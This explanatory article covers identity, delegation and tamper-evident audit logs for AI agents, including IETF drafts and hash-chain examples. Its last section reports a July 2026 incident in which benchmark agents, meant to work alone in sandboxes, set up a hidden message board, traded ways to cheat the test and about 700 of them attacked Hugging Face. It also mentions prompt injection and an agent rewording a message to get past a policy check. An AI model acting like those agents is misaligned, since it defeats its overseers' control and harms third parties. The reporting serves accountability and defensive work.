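The key pair also helps against token theft. A *bearer token* works for anyone who holds it, so an attacker who finds one in a log file or a crash dump can use it for a new transaction with a larger amount. A *key-bound* token is useful only to someone who also has the matching private key. In the WIMSE design, the workload's identity token contains its public key. With each request, the workload also sends a very short-lived proof token signed with the private key. The proof covers the intended recipient,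 an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. An attacker who copies only the identity token can't produce a new proof.

Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. The program around the model keeps the key and signs the orders, so an attacker cannot use *prompt injection* (text planted where the model will read it as an instruction) to make the model reveal the key. The attacker may still get the model to choose a bad order, which the program will sign like any other.

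A workload credential may not identify a single instance. If the deployer runs the user's agent and its sub-agent as two conversations inside one program, a check on the program finds one workload. Both conversations can then use the same key, and the agency will see one agent. When Rampalli presented the shared-credential problem in July, somebody asked how sub-agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Running them inside one program is one way this could happen. The deployer can prevent it by giving each sub-agent its own key and identifier, but the credential format won't do that by itself.

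### Each step may only narrow authority

In most designs, an agent in a chain can pass on some or all of its authority but never more. `81c4` may search and book, so it can let `9d07` book but not open the traveller's bank account.

South describes two ways to apply the rule. In token exchange, the agent asks the authorization server for a narrower token each time, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With *macaroons* and *biscuits*, two newer token formats, the holder can add restrictions without contacting the issuer. This suits an agent that starts dozens of helpers in a few seconds, but the tokens are harder to cancel because the issuer may have no record of them.

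Narrowing could have prevented one of the possible mistakes. If the 400-euro limit was in the parent's token, it would also have been in the sub-agent's, whether or not the parent included it in the delegation message. `9d07` would have tried to buy the business-class seat, the agency's server would have rejected the order, and the traveller would have had no ticket instead of the wrong one. But narrowing can't add the limit if nobody put it in at the start.

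*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) identifies another problem: often only the issuer's own policy enforces the rule, and the recipient has no way to check. The token for `9d07` has a single `scope` and no record of what `81c4` was allowed to do, so the agency can't verify that the second delegation was narrower than the first.

### A delegation that the user signs

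In the exchange above, the authorization server vouches for the whole chain. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user should sign the first link. The user logs in with an OpenID provider (a company such as Google that confirms who people are to other services) and registers the agent there. Three tokens then travel together:

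1. The user's ID token, the same kind that people already use for everyday logins.
2. An agent-ID token, with a unique identifier and perhaps the agent's documentation and known limitations. Here the proposal builds on the instance IDs of Chan, who is one of its authors.
3. A delegation token, which the user signs. It contains references to the other two, such as their hashes, and sets out the agent's permissions and an expiry time or a place to check for cancellation.

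A delegation signed by the user is better evidence than a server's record, because the deployer could not invent one later. The advantage shrinks if the deployer's own app holds the user's signing key, and some app would probably hold the key for ordinary travellers.

South and colleagues also describe how to turn the user's words into a rule that software can enforce. A language model translates "book me something cheap, 400 euros at most" into a structured policy, which the user reviews before it takes effect. They recommend writing such policies mainly about resources (which accounts, files or services the agent may use), since ordinary software can enforce those limits even when someone has deceived the model. Limits on tasks, such as "cheap" in this request, are harder to write down.

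The paper acknowledges several weaknesses. The model may mistranslate, and the user may miss the mistake, particularly in a long policy. An attacker could target the translation step. Users would have to sign in separately for each service, and the OpenID provider could track which services their agents visit. When the limits apply to someone else's system, that party has to enforce them. The paper leaves measuring the translation's reliability to later work, so the most doubtful part of the design remains untested.

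The OpenID Foundation paper, published nine months later with the same lead author, is more precise about the limits of existing OAuth methods. South concludes that they work well when an agent uses several tools inside one organisation while the user is present, but fall short when agents cross between organisations, keep working after the user has left, or start other agents. No popular protocol supports an agent that serves a whole team whose members have different permissions.

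### Where the chain breaks

When an agent comes from another organisation, the agency can check its token's signature only if it knows the public key of the deployer's server and has reason to trust that server. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that the agent exchange its token for a signed grant at the deployer's server, then present the grant to the agency's authorization server, which issues its own token. This works when the two servers already have a relationship. Reece addresses the case where the agent comes from a company the agency has never heard of. A protocol can fetch that company's keys, but somebody has to establish separately, at least once, that the keys belong to the real business. After that, the companies can maintain that trust when keys change.

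Checking every token with the deployer's server would help with freshness, but it would slow each request, make the agency dependent on another company's uptime, and reveal to the deployer where its users shop. Reece therefore wants the agency to be able to decide from the token and the agency's own stored data.

When the agency's agent contacts the airline's, the chain needs another link. The agency could pass on `user-123` as the subject or present itself as the buyer. In the second case, the airline would receive a valid token that doesn't identify the traveller. The correct choice depends on whom the agency was acting for, which is a question of agency law. Reece would require that no intermediary can silently change the person at the root of the chain. He would also have services check the user's rights separately from the agent's. Otherwise, an agent with permission to change bookings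 could be tricked into changing a stranger's booking, which security engineers call the *confused deputy* problem.

Many services don't accept delegation tokens. Sweeney (2026), an engineer building a commercial product for this problem, described consumer agents that shop across retail sites where the only proof of authority is a session cookie, the small file that keeps a browser logged in. The same problem can occur inside a company, where a gateway may accept a detailed agent token and swap it for the plain API key that an older system requires. The older system's log then contains only the key, and an investigator needs the gateway's records to connect it to a user and an agent.

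Authority is harder still to prove for agents that operate a web browser, because they click through pages as the user would and bypass the controls on APIs. Under Web Bot Auth, another IETF effort, such agents sign their web requests. The signature authenticates the platform that runs the agent, which helps a site decide whom to let in, but it doesn't establish what a particular user allowed.

Key-bound tokens protect against a copied token, but a thief with the private key can produce valid signatures for anything `9d07` could sign. Bu (2026), in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols*, suggests that a successful check should return a modest result such as "holder of enrolled key", without implying anything about authority. A counter that goes up with each use can hint that two copies of a key are active, though Bu treats this only as a warning sign.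 Specialised hardware makes keys harder to extract, and a short lifetime gives the thief less time, but neither helps much if the attacker controls the parent, which can request credentials for new sub-agents.

*When revocation comes too late.* A token exchange is a one-time event, and Jones and colleagues do not require a server that cancels the first token to cancel the ones that came from it. Individual systems can add this, for example through the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets services notify one another almost immediately that a user has withdrawn access. But even if the agency updated its list of cancelled tokens every five minutes, which would be quick by most standards, `9d07` could start, buy the ticket and stop between two updates. A traveller who first learned of the purchase from a confirmation e-mail would then have nothing left to revoke.

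South suggests capping the number of operations a credential permits, to limit the damage if revocation is delayed. The sensible cap for booking a flight is one, which would have prevented the purchase of a second business-class ticket.

### The IETF drafts in late 2026

Token exchange is an established standard, but the work on agents is mostly in draft. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Dissanayaka and Senarath, 2025) proposed that users consent to a specific agent by name, but the draft expired in February 2026. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) uses key-bound tokens, narrows permissions through token exchange, and identifies the particular instance of the agent software. At an OAuth meeting in June 2026, George Fletcher reported 32 drafts on agents and delegation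 in six months (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03*, 2026).

The same minutes show that the participants had settled little. Bjorn Hjelm complained of many solutions without agreement on the problem. Fletcher thought that `sub` and `act` were not enough to represent agents. Dick Hardt, who reported three deployments of an alternative called AAuth, doubted that OAuth was the right foundation. The group has since adopted a new charter, the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), which commits it to work on delegation for automated agents, including agents that act across several organisations. Its milestones for December 2026 are the consolidated OAuth 2.1 and *transaction tokens*, which tie a permission to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. These tokens would come closest to setting a 400-euro limit, but so far they are mainly used inside a single organisation.

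The workload approach is further along. The WIMSE group adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues as a basis for its work, and by September the group's own document had replaced it. The text is not yet a standard. There were objections in July that the draft blurred its definitions, and one participant doubted that every agent is a workload.

The underlying disagreement is about how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by some of the same team, argues that the standards already exist and that people have failed to put them together. Reece replies, in effect, that no widely deployed mechanism lets one company independently verify a narrowed chain from another, with working revocation and an audit trail. The IDPro argument is convincing for an agent that works inside one business, but the flight involved at least three, and Reece seems to be right about that case.

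### What a valid chain proves

If every check on the sub-agent's order succeeded, the agency can show that the sender had the private key for `9d07`, and that the deployer's server had given that identifier permission, by way of `81c4`, to book flights for `user-123`. It can also show that the permission had not expired. This evidence would refute a claim that the order came from an unknown program with no connection to the traveller's account.

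The scope would not show that the traveller wanted a business-class ticket, because it covers a class of actions that the traveller approved before anyone knew which fare would be on offer. A fresh approval for the particular purchase would be better evidence. Kasselman and colleagues insist that such an approval go through the authorization server, for instance as a notification on the user's phone, because a click on "OK" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. Reece would also tie the approval to the exact action and make it valid for one use only. Signed purchase instructions apply a similar idea to payments. Even so, Reece notes, the proof concerns what the system undertook to display, which people may not have understood or even read. If agents ask dozens of times a day, many users will approve without thinking.

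The chain also doesn't show that the sub-agent reasoned well. If the airline's agent falsely wrote that only flexible fares were valid on this route, and `9d07` believed it, every signature would still be valid. Reece puts this sort of misuse outside the scope of delegation, because a token can limit what an agent may do but can't stop the agent from misusing the permissions it has. An investigator needs a record of what `9d07` read to find out whether something misled it.

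Reece also describes a case that a court could easily overlook, in which the sub-agent holds a valid token but also has another means of access, such as the traveller's saved login in a browser. If it bought the ticket through the browser, the token is genuine and its limits are the ones the traveller set, but those limits never applied to the purchase.

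## Recording and signing what an instance did

To explain why an order for 2,300 euros went out, someone needs a record of what `9d07` read, what it was allowed to do and what it sent, stored somewhere that outlasts the sub-agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz, whose draft supplied the flight example, propose a way to keep such records across several companies. An auditor would use the records after the event to compare what the agents did with what the user asked for. The draft does not cover stopping a bad purchase while it is happening.

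### Four types of record

Ordinary logs tend to contain bare events. A bank's log might have an entry for "payment executed" with nothing to connect the payment to what the customer wanted or approved. The draft therefore defines four types of record:

- An *interaction record* contains prompts, replies, approvals and refusals. It can also contain a conversation between two agents.
- An *action record* describes something an agent did to another system, such as a call to a booking service.
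- A *delegation record* sets out who passed authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- An *authorization transition record* describes a change in permissions, such as a first grant, an extra approval or a revocation. It contains the permissions before and after the change, so an auditor who puts these records in order can work out what an agent was allowed to do at any given second.

Each record also contains a reference to the previous event and a *trace identifier*, a string that stays the same for the whole job. Agents pass the identifier along in the access token or in the headers of their web requests. Each company keeps its own records. An auditor with the trace identifier can ask every company for its records of the job and put them in order, so nobody has to collect them centrally.

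The user's software, the agent and the outside service all keep records because none of them sees the whole job, and each may have a reason to misreport its part. The draft calls for a service to record the request as it arrived, whatever the agent later reports. If the deployer's log has an order for 380 euros and the agency's has one for 2,300, an auditor can compare them and see that at least one is wrong.

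### The flight, record by record

The records of the traveller's purchase might look like this. All of them have the same trace identifier.

| Record | Type | Who keeps it | Contents | Follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `int-1` | Interaction | The traveller's app | "Book me a cheap flight, 400 euros at most" | – |
| `auth-1` | Authorization transition | The deployer | The traveller approves, and `81c4` may now search for and book flights | `int-1` |
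| `del-1` | Delegation | The deployer | `81c4` lets `9d07` book flights for 60 seconds | `auth-1` |
| `int-2` | Interaction | The deployer | `81c4` to `9d07`: "Book the cheapest seat the agency has" | `del-1` |
| `int-3` | Interaction | The deployer and the agency | The agency's agent offers one seat, in business class, for 2,300 euros with no cancellation | `int-2` |
| `act-1` | Action | The agency, with the deployer's own version | `9d07` orders that seat for `user-123` | `int-3` |
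| `act-2` | Action | The airline | The agency's agent orders the same seat at the same price | `act-1` |

`act-1` shows that the traveller's own side exceeded the limit, because the order was already for 2,300 euros when it reached the agency. Neither the agency's agent nor the airline's raised the price afterwards. `int-2` shows that `81c4` caused the mistake by leaving the 400-euro limit out of its message to its sub-agent. If `int-2` had included the limit, `9d07` would be at fault. If `act-1` had been an order for an economy seat at 380 euros and `act-2` an order for business class, the traveller could hold the agency responsible.

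In the draft's style, the agency's version of `act-1` could read:

```json
{
  "event_id": "act-1",
  "trace_id": "trace-7f2",
  "parent_id": "int-3",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-28T00:00:31Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": { "type": "agent", "id": "tripbot-3:9d07" },
  "on_behalf_of": { "type": "user", "id": "user-123" },
  "action": {
    "type": "api_call",
    "target": "booking.agency.example",
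    "operation": "create_order",
    "parameters": { "cabin": "business", "price_eur": 2300 }
  },
  "delegation_chain": ["user-123", "tripbot-3:81c4", "tripbot-3:9d07"]
}
```

The `parameters` line is an addition to the draft's sample action record, which has fields for the target and the operation but none for details such as a price. Without the price, this record would be nearly useless to the traveller. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves a simple general version of this point. If the record format omits a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the records whether an agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains.

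They also warn about logs that record only the actions that succeeded. In their example, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the final e-mail, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent did its job properly or found a way around the check.

### Linking records in a hash chain

The agency's version of `act-1` is good evidence only if the agency hasn't edited it since October, and the deployer's files have the same weakness. A *hash chain* makes edits detectable. For each new record, software computes

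h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

where H is a hash function, ‖ means that the two pieces are joined end to end, and h_(i−1) is the hash from the previous step. The starting value h_0 is fixed in advance. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point.

A toy version is easy to check by hand. It replaces H with a function that multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 1,009. The starting hash is h_0 = 1. Suppose the deployer's log has three records, each reduced to one number: the traveller's limit (400), the maximum price that `9d07` gave the agency's agent (0, because it gave none), and the price of the order (2,300). After the complaint, the deployer changes the second record to 400, so that the agency appears to have ignored a limit.

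| | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 431 | 400 | 431 |
| 2 | 0 | 244 | 400 | 644 |
| 3 | 2,300 | 783 | 2,300 | 66 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds that the stored hashes, 244 and 783, no longer fit the records. (A second record of 1,009 would also give 244, so the toy formula, unlike a real hash function, offers no protection.)

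The chain can't show that a record was never written. If the software never recorded that `9d07` had first asked for a cheaper seat, the other records still form a valid chain. The chain also can't show that someone cut records off the end, since 431 and 244 form a valid chain on their own.

The other, more serious gap is that whoever runs the log can recompute its hashes. The deployer could alter the second record, replace the hashes 244 and 783 with 644 and 66, and give the auditor a chain in which every hash is correct. The auditor can detect this only if someone outside the deployer's control received the hash 783 before the deployer rewrote the log.

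### Who should hold the evidence

Kühlewind and Birkholz insist that an agent's own records, though useful for debugging, don't by themselves give a third party proof that the operator can't later disown. They want an independent auditing service to sign the records. They also allow the program that hosts an agent to do the recording, which takes fewer resources, as long as the records then go to an outside log. In a third arrangement, the companies send each other copies over the connection they are already using. The draft rates this below an independent store because each company still runs its own store. It may work better than that rating suggests in a dispute like the traveller's, because an agency that received the deployer's records at the time of the order has no motive to help the deployer rewrite them.

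A *transparency log* is a more formal outside witness. The deployer submits a signed record, or just its hash, and gets back a signed receipt. The deployer then can't plausibly deny that the record existed with that content when the log accepted it.

Such logs usually arrange their hashes in a *Merkle tree*. Software hashes each record, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until one hash, the *root*, covers everything. Suppose a log has four records and the agency has a trustworthy copy of the root. To check that the second record is in the log, the agency needs only the hash of the first record and the combined hash of the third and fourth. It hashes the second record, combines that hash with the other two, and compares the result with the root. For 10,000 records it would need at most 14 hashes, whereas with a plain chain it might have to recompute thousands of links. A different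 proof shows that today's log begins with exactly the contents of yesterday's, so the log's operator has only added to it. Certificate Transparency, which covers billions of website security certificates, works this way.

A dishonest log operator could still show the agency one history and the deployer another. People can discover this only by comparing roots, so the draft recommends that anyone worried about a compromised log register records with several logs and check that they agree.

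A *trusted timestamp* is a simpler service in which an outside party receives a hash of the record, adds the current time, signs both and sends them back. This proves that the record existed by that time, but not that it is accurate, because a deployer could write a false record immediately after the action and have it timestamped.

None of this forces anyone to write a record, but *attestation* can help by showing which software a server was running. A component of the server's hardware computes a hash of the software the server has loaded and signs it with a key that the software can't read. A separate verifier then compares the hash with that of an approved version. Suppose the deployer uses a recording program that is known to write a record for every tool call. If the attestation shows that this program was running at 00:00:31, a missing action record needs an explanation. Attestations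 range from a company's own statement to evidence from hardware, and where the evidence is unavailable, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest recording its absence. No attestation covers actions that bypass the recorder, such as a purchase through a browser with a saved login.

The links between records also help the auditor. `act-1` refers to `int-3`, so if the deployer claims the conversation never happened, the auditor can ask the agency for its copy.

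### Checking a signature after the key is gone

If an agent signs its own records, the draft requires a key tied to its short-lived credential, never a shared long-term key. The private key of `9d07` will therefore be gone within minutes, but the public key is enough for later checks. Somebody who wants to check the deployer's signed version of `act-1` three months later needs:

1. the record and its signature;
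2. the credential of `9d07`, which contains its public key and the deployer's signature;
3. the deployer's public key as it was in October, from a source that the deployer could not have altered since;
4. a receipt or timestamp showing that the record's signature existed before the credential expired.

The fourth item lets the checker confirm that the signature was made while the credential was valid. Without it, anyone who had kept or stolen a copy of the private key could sign a false record in January and backdate it to October. Even with it, a thief who used the key while the credential was valid would go undetected.

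The second and third items are easy to lose. An expired credential looks useless to a system administrator, and a company that replaces its keys every few months has little everyday reason to keep the old public ones. A sensible archive would store all four items together.

The auditing service can also sign the record with its own key. A permanent organisation's key is much easier to find years later, but the signed record is then the service's testimony about what the sub-agent did. Under the draft, the record format would distinguish the party that signed from the agent that acted.

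### What recording costs in practice

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3: no protection, append-only storage, a hash chain, and signatures that outsiders can verify. To show that the top grade is practical, they report on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, allows it, blocks it or holds it for human review, and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 per cent of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes one to thirty seconds to produce its output, so users would hardly notice the delay. Delay is therefore a weak reason for not keeping signed records, at least for agents that act a few times a minute.

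The same tests are weaker evidence on safety. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, but the tests don't show how it would do against an attacker who had studied it. A more direct shortcoming for attribution is that its records identify the session and the agent that made the call but not the full chain above it, so they could identify `9d07` without leading to `81c4`.

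Nian and colleagues argue that ordinary agents have security flaws that make them unlikely to produce trustworthy records. They cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Most concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The argument is plausible, but the scan didn't check how well the six projects keep records.

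An investigator without logs may still be able to work out which agent wrote a text. One method slightly biases each agent's choice of words according to a secret key, and someone with the keys can later estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. When the testers removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent, against 0 to 4 per cent for other methods. Somebody must set this up before the agents run. Because the method relies on word choice, it would not show which agent bought a plane ticket if the order contained only a flight number and a price.

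*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) covers agents that run on a person's own computer, where no company keeps a log. Its system, PunkGo, makes agents submit their actions to one small program, which checks their permissions, adds each permitted action to a Merkle-tree log and returns a receipt. In one test, Zhang submitted five actions and then edited the third record directly in the database. The record's hash changed, and the proof against the original root failed, as intended.

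Read actions took a median of 0.7 milliseconds and other actions about 1.3, and the system handled roughly 400 actions per second. With 10,000 records, a proof was 448 bytes and took 19 milliseconds to generate. A test with 100,000 records was impractical because the current code reloads all the hashes for every new entry. This can be fixed, and it probably doesn't matter to someone whose agents act a few hundred times a day.

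PunkGo's limits are more instructive than its speed:

- A user with full control of the computer can stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree. This is the rewriting problem again, and here the person with control may be the one asking for a refund. Zhang acknowledges that the roots would have to go to an outside party. PunkGo can export them in signed form but doesn't yet do the rest.
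- The log contains what agents claim. When an agent runs a command, it submits hashes of the input and output, and PunkGo checks that they are in the right format without checking that they match anything real.
- Refused attempts leave no trace. In a test of 20 actions, the 15 permitted ones produced records and the 5 forbidden ones did not. If `9d07` had tried to open the traveller's bank account before buying the ticket, an investigator would certainly want to know. Zhang describes logging refusals as a possible extension.

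The second limit is a good reason to require, as the draft does, records from the service as well as the agent. The agency knows what order it received, regardless of what the sub-agent claims to have sent.

### Three problems the draft leaves open

Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design does not deal with a hostile service that refuses to record what happened at its boundary. If the airline keeps no records, the auditor has the agency's record of what it sent and the ticket that came back, but no account of what the airline's agent did in between. A contract could require the airline to keep records, and a court might draw conclusions from its failure to do so, but neither would supply the missing record.

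The design also doesn't protect against collusion among all the operators. An outside log makes records hard to change later, but companies that agree on a false account in advance can register it on time, with valid signatures and matching trace identifiers. This seems unlikely over one airline ticket, but it is easier to imagine where one corporate group owns the agent, the shop and the audit store. The traveller would then have only their own evidence, such as a saved copy of the request and the card statement.

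The draft's last exclusion is the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether the model pursues what its users want. Suppose `int-2` had contained the 400-euro limit and `9d07` had bought the ticket anyway. The records would prove that it did. They might include the model's written reasoning, if the model's provider exposes it, but even an exact copy of that reasoning may not accurately explain what caused the purchase. The traveller probably doesn't need to know the cause to get a refund, but the deployer does need to know it to stop the next sub-agent from doing the same.

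### Keeping the contents private

Interaction records are useful because they contain what the user wanted, which also makes them sensitive. Flanagan compares knowing that someone visited several airline websites with knowing that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that suited a medical condition and got them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A full audit trail would keep all of those details in one file.

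The draft's main solution is to register only a hash of each conversation and leave the text with the deployer until an auditor needs it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest treating tool output the same way, or encrypting it so that only a particular auditor can read it.

An outsider could work out a short, predictable record such as "business, 2,300 euros" from its hash by hashing each plausible version until one matches. The deployer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the record before hashing it, but needs to keep that value so the auditor can check the hash.

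Registration also reveals that something happened at a certain time, even if the contents are secret. The trace identifier and the links between records show roughly how big the job was, which agents took part and how the work was divided. Companies already mine this kind of data in ordinary systems to profile accounts. The draft's remedy is to replace the earlier part of the chain with an opaque code when a request leaves the company. As with pairwise identifiers, only the deployer could then look up `81c4`.

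The draft leaves retention periods to a later document on good practice. This omission is awkward because a hash in a permanent log is useless once the conversation is gone. Privacy law complicates retention, since people may have a right to have their data erased and nobody can remove an entry from an append-only log. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when the person asks for erasure. The tree contains hashes of the encrypted text, so the proofs for everyone else still work. PunkGo doesn't implement this yet, and legal duties to keep logs may override some erasure requests. The method also needs a safeguard, because a deployer facing a complaint could destroy the key to the conversation that would prove the deployer wrong.

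### The proposal at the IETF

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a "birds of a feather" session, a meeting where participants discuss whether a subject deserves a working group. It lists Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents and estimates attendance at about 100. Kühlewind argued that most of the components already existed, including token exchange, attestation and transparency logs, and that the main new piece would be a common data model for the records. The request's status changed to "Declined" on 6 July, with no public reason in its history.

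The subject got a session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November. The agenda allotted 90 minutes, a third of them for open discussion of the scope and charter, and excluded presentations of draft solutions. Kühlewind gave an overview of the architecture, and other speakers were scheduled to cover end users, companies that set up cloud services, and the auditing of audio and text. This gave the people who would have to keep these records a chance to argue about their purpose before anyone fixed a format. The field names in the September draft are still placeholders, and the draft expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it.

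## What investigators could reconstruct from the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, investigators had to work out what hundreds of AI instances had done without common identifiers, signed delegations or trace numbers. OpenAI had been testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an AI agent must break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access, and was supposed to work alone.

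Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents could all reach Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software packages. On 8 July some of them began leaving messages there by creating folders with the text as their names.

Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board. They swapped ways to cheat and looked for clues to how the test was scored, and the search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 joined an attack on it. They were running commands on its production servers by the afternoon of 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th. The counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a non-profit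 that evaluates AI models, carried out with the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR counts each run of a model as one agent, so its agents are instances, though some ran for days.

### How the trail led to OpenAI

Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions but did not know who was behind them. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI models to put the events in order, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days they would normally have expected. They had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they can't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials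 to an outside company.

Investigators reconstructed enough of the attack to close the holes and replace the credentials, but they did not identify the attacker. When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it said it still didn't know which model was behind it. Its first account of the timing was also provisional. It described an attacker moving through its systems "over a weekend", while *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

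OpenAI linked the attack to its own models somewhat by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's research systems led its security staff to an account on a third company's storage service, where the agents had been keeping files. Some of the files contained Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI reported the credentials on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly named its own models as the source.

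So the attribution to a company rested on a few matching credentials, a storage account and a hostname, none of which identifies an instance or even a model. The attribution also required records from both sides, which mostly supports Chocron and colleagues' point that the provider's logs are needed. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face would still have had the hostname, but perhaps little else linking the attack to a particular company.

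### Tracing 100 messages

Working out which agents had done what was a much bigger job. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens.

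For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts rather than 1,300. OpenAI staff had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the set was, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six with a more detailed search. It then repeated the check with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 per cent of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple text search for every ExploitGym transcript from the period that mentioned the board, which produced 1,196.

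Investigators could not have learned from the 285 transcripts alone that most of the attack was missing from them. They could learn it from the board because it was a second record of the same events and nobody had selected its contents. This is a better argument for keeping separate records than any in the IETF drafts.

The investigators ran the test again with the larger set. They sampled 100 messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out file transfers, and had an AI analyst search all the transcripts for the exact action that wrote each message. The analyst found it for 93. For another six, it found the agent that had probably written the message or a script that sent it, but not the action itself. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

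The six are instructive. In three cases the transcript stopped before the message went out, by between 30 minutes and three and a half hours. Two more messages fell in a stretch that the transcript had lost. Both came from the same agent, whose later reasoning refers to messages of its own that it didn't remember sending. (METR's breakdown of the six actually adds up to seven, probably because it counts one message from a background script twice.)

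METR estimates that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board, and that the dataset contains a bit over 90 per cent of that activity. An investigator therefore has nearly all the suspects, but for nearly one act in ten may have the right suspect and no record of the act.

For 99 traced out of a sample of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 94.5 per cent to nearly 100, and for 93 out of 100 it runs from about 86 to 97. The claim of "well over 95 per cent" is therefore slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, though it may well be right. The test also covers only messages on the board. Identifying which agent copied a particular Hugging Face database would require matching the transcripts against Hugging Face's log. METR relied on the two companies' own timelines for the technical details of the break-in.

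### Missing times, borrowed names and lost hours

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times in the time available, so the investigators estimated them. Whenever an agent had seen the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, the investigators used that time as a fixed point. They then spaced the actions between fixed points evenly. To test this method, they hid known times one by one and tried to predict them. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the predictions were within five minutes.

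That result probably overstates the accuracy of the timestamps, because known times tend to come in clusters and the test mostly measured the easy stretches. The worst error was about nine hours. Errors of a few minutes don't matter for most purposes, but they do when the question is who did something first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified a record before the agent that showed the others how, and it could not rule out that its own timestamps were wrong.

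The agents' names also caused trouble, because the agents chose their own and usually based them on their task. The agent that started the board called itself PHASEONE10841, after the program it had to break into and the number of the flaw. Ten hours later, another agent arrived with the same task and a larger budget, and chose a name that also began with PHASEONE. (METR prints it as PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest.) It took over the first agent's notes and went on to direct much of the work. Until their third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. Other duplicates, such as 23619B, 23619E and 23619F, were even harder to tell apart.

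Nothing stopped an agent from using another's name. On 13 July one agent admitted on the board that it had posted as another by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began posting a public key beside their names and signing their later messages, which is roughly what Ramil and colleagues propose, without the ledger. METR counted 19 keys and 429 signed messages by the end of that day. But nothing tied a name to a particular instance, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

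Artifactory did little to help investigators tell the agents apart. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research agents had shared one credential for it. OpenAI withdrew that credential a few days before the attack, but the agents found they could use the new board without logging in. Neither arrangement identified individual agents, so investigators had to use the transcripts to establish who had written what. Once METR had the larger set of transcripts, it concluded that a name usually belonged to one agent throughout.

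The transcripts had gaps, though. An agent's container sometimes reverted to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but not the messages the agent had posted to the board. METR first calculated that 7.5 per cent of the agents' running time on the board had been lost to such resets, then lowered its estimate of the lost activity to 3 or 4 per cent. OpenAI redacted the reasons for the correction, so readers cannot check it.

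The copy of the board may also be incomplete or altered, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator access to the systems that ran Artifactory. METR saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed, and thinks it unlikely that they altered much. There is much less evidence from the weeks before the attack. On 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the earlier board from the running system. OpenAI says it preserved the old storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before 6 July.

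### Can a transcript be trusted?

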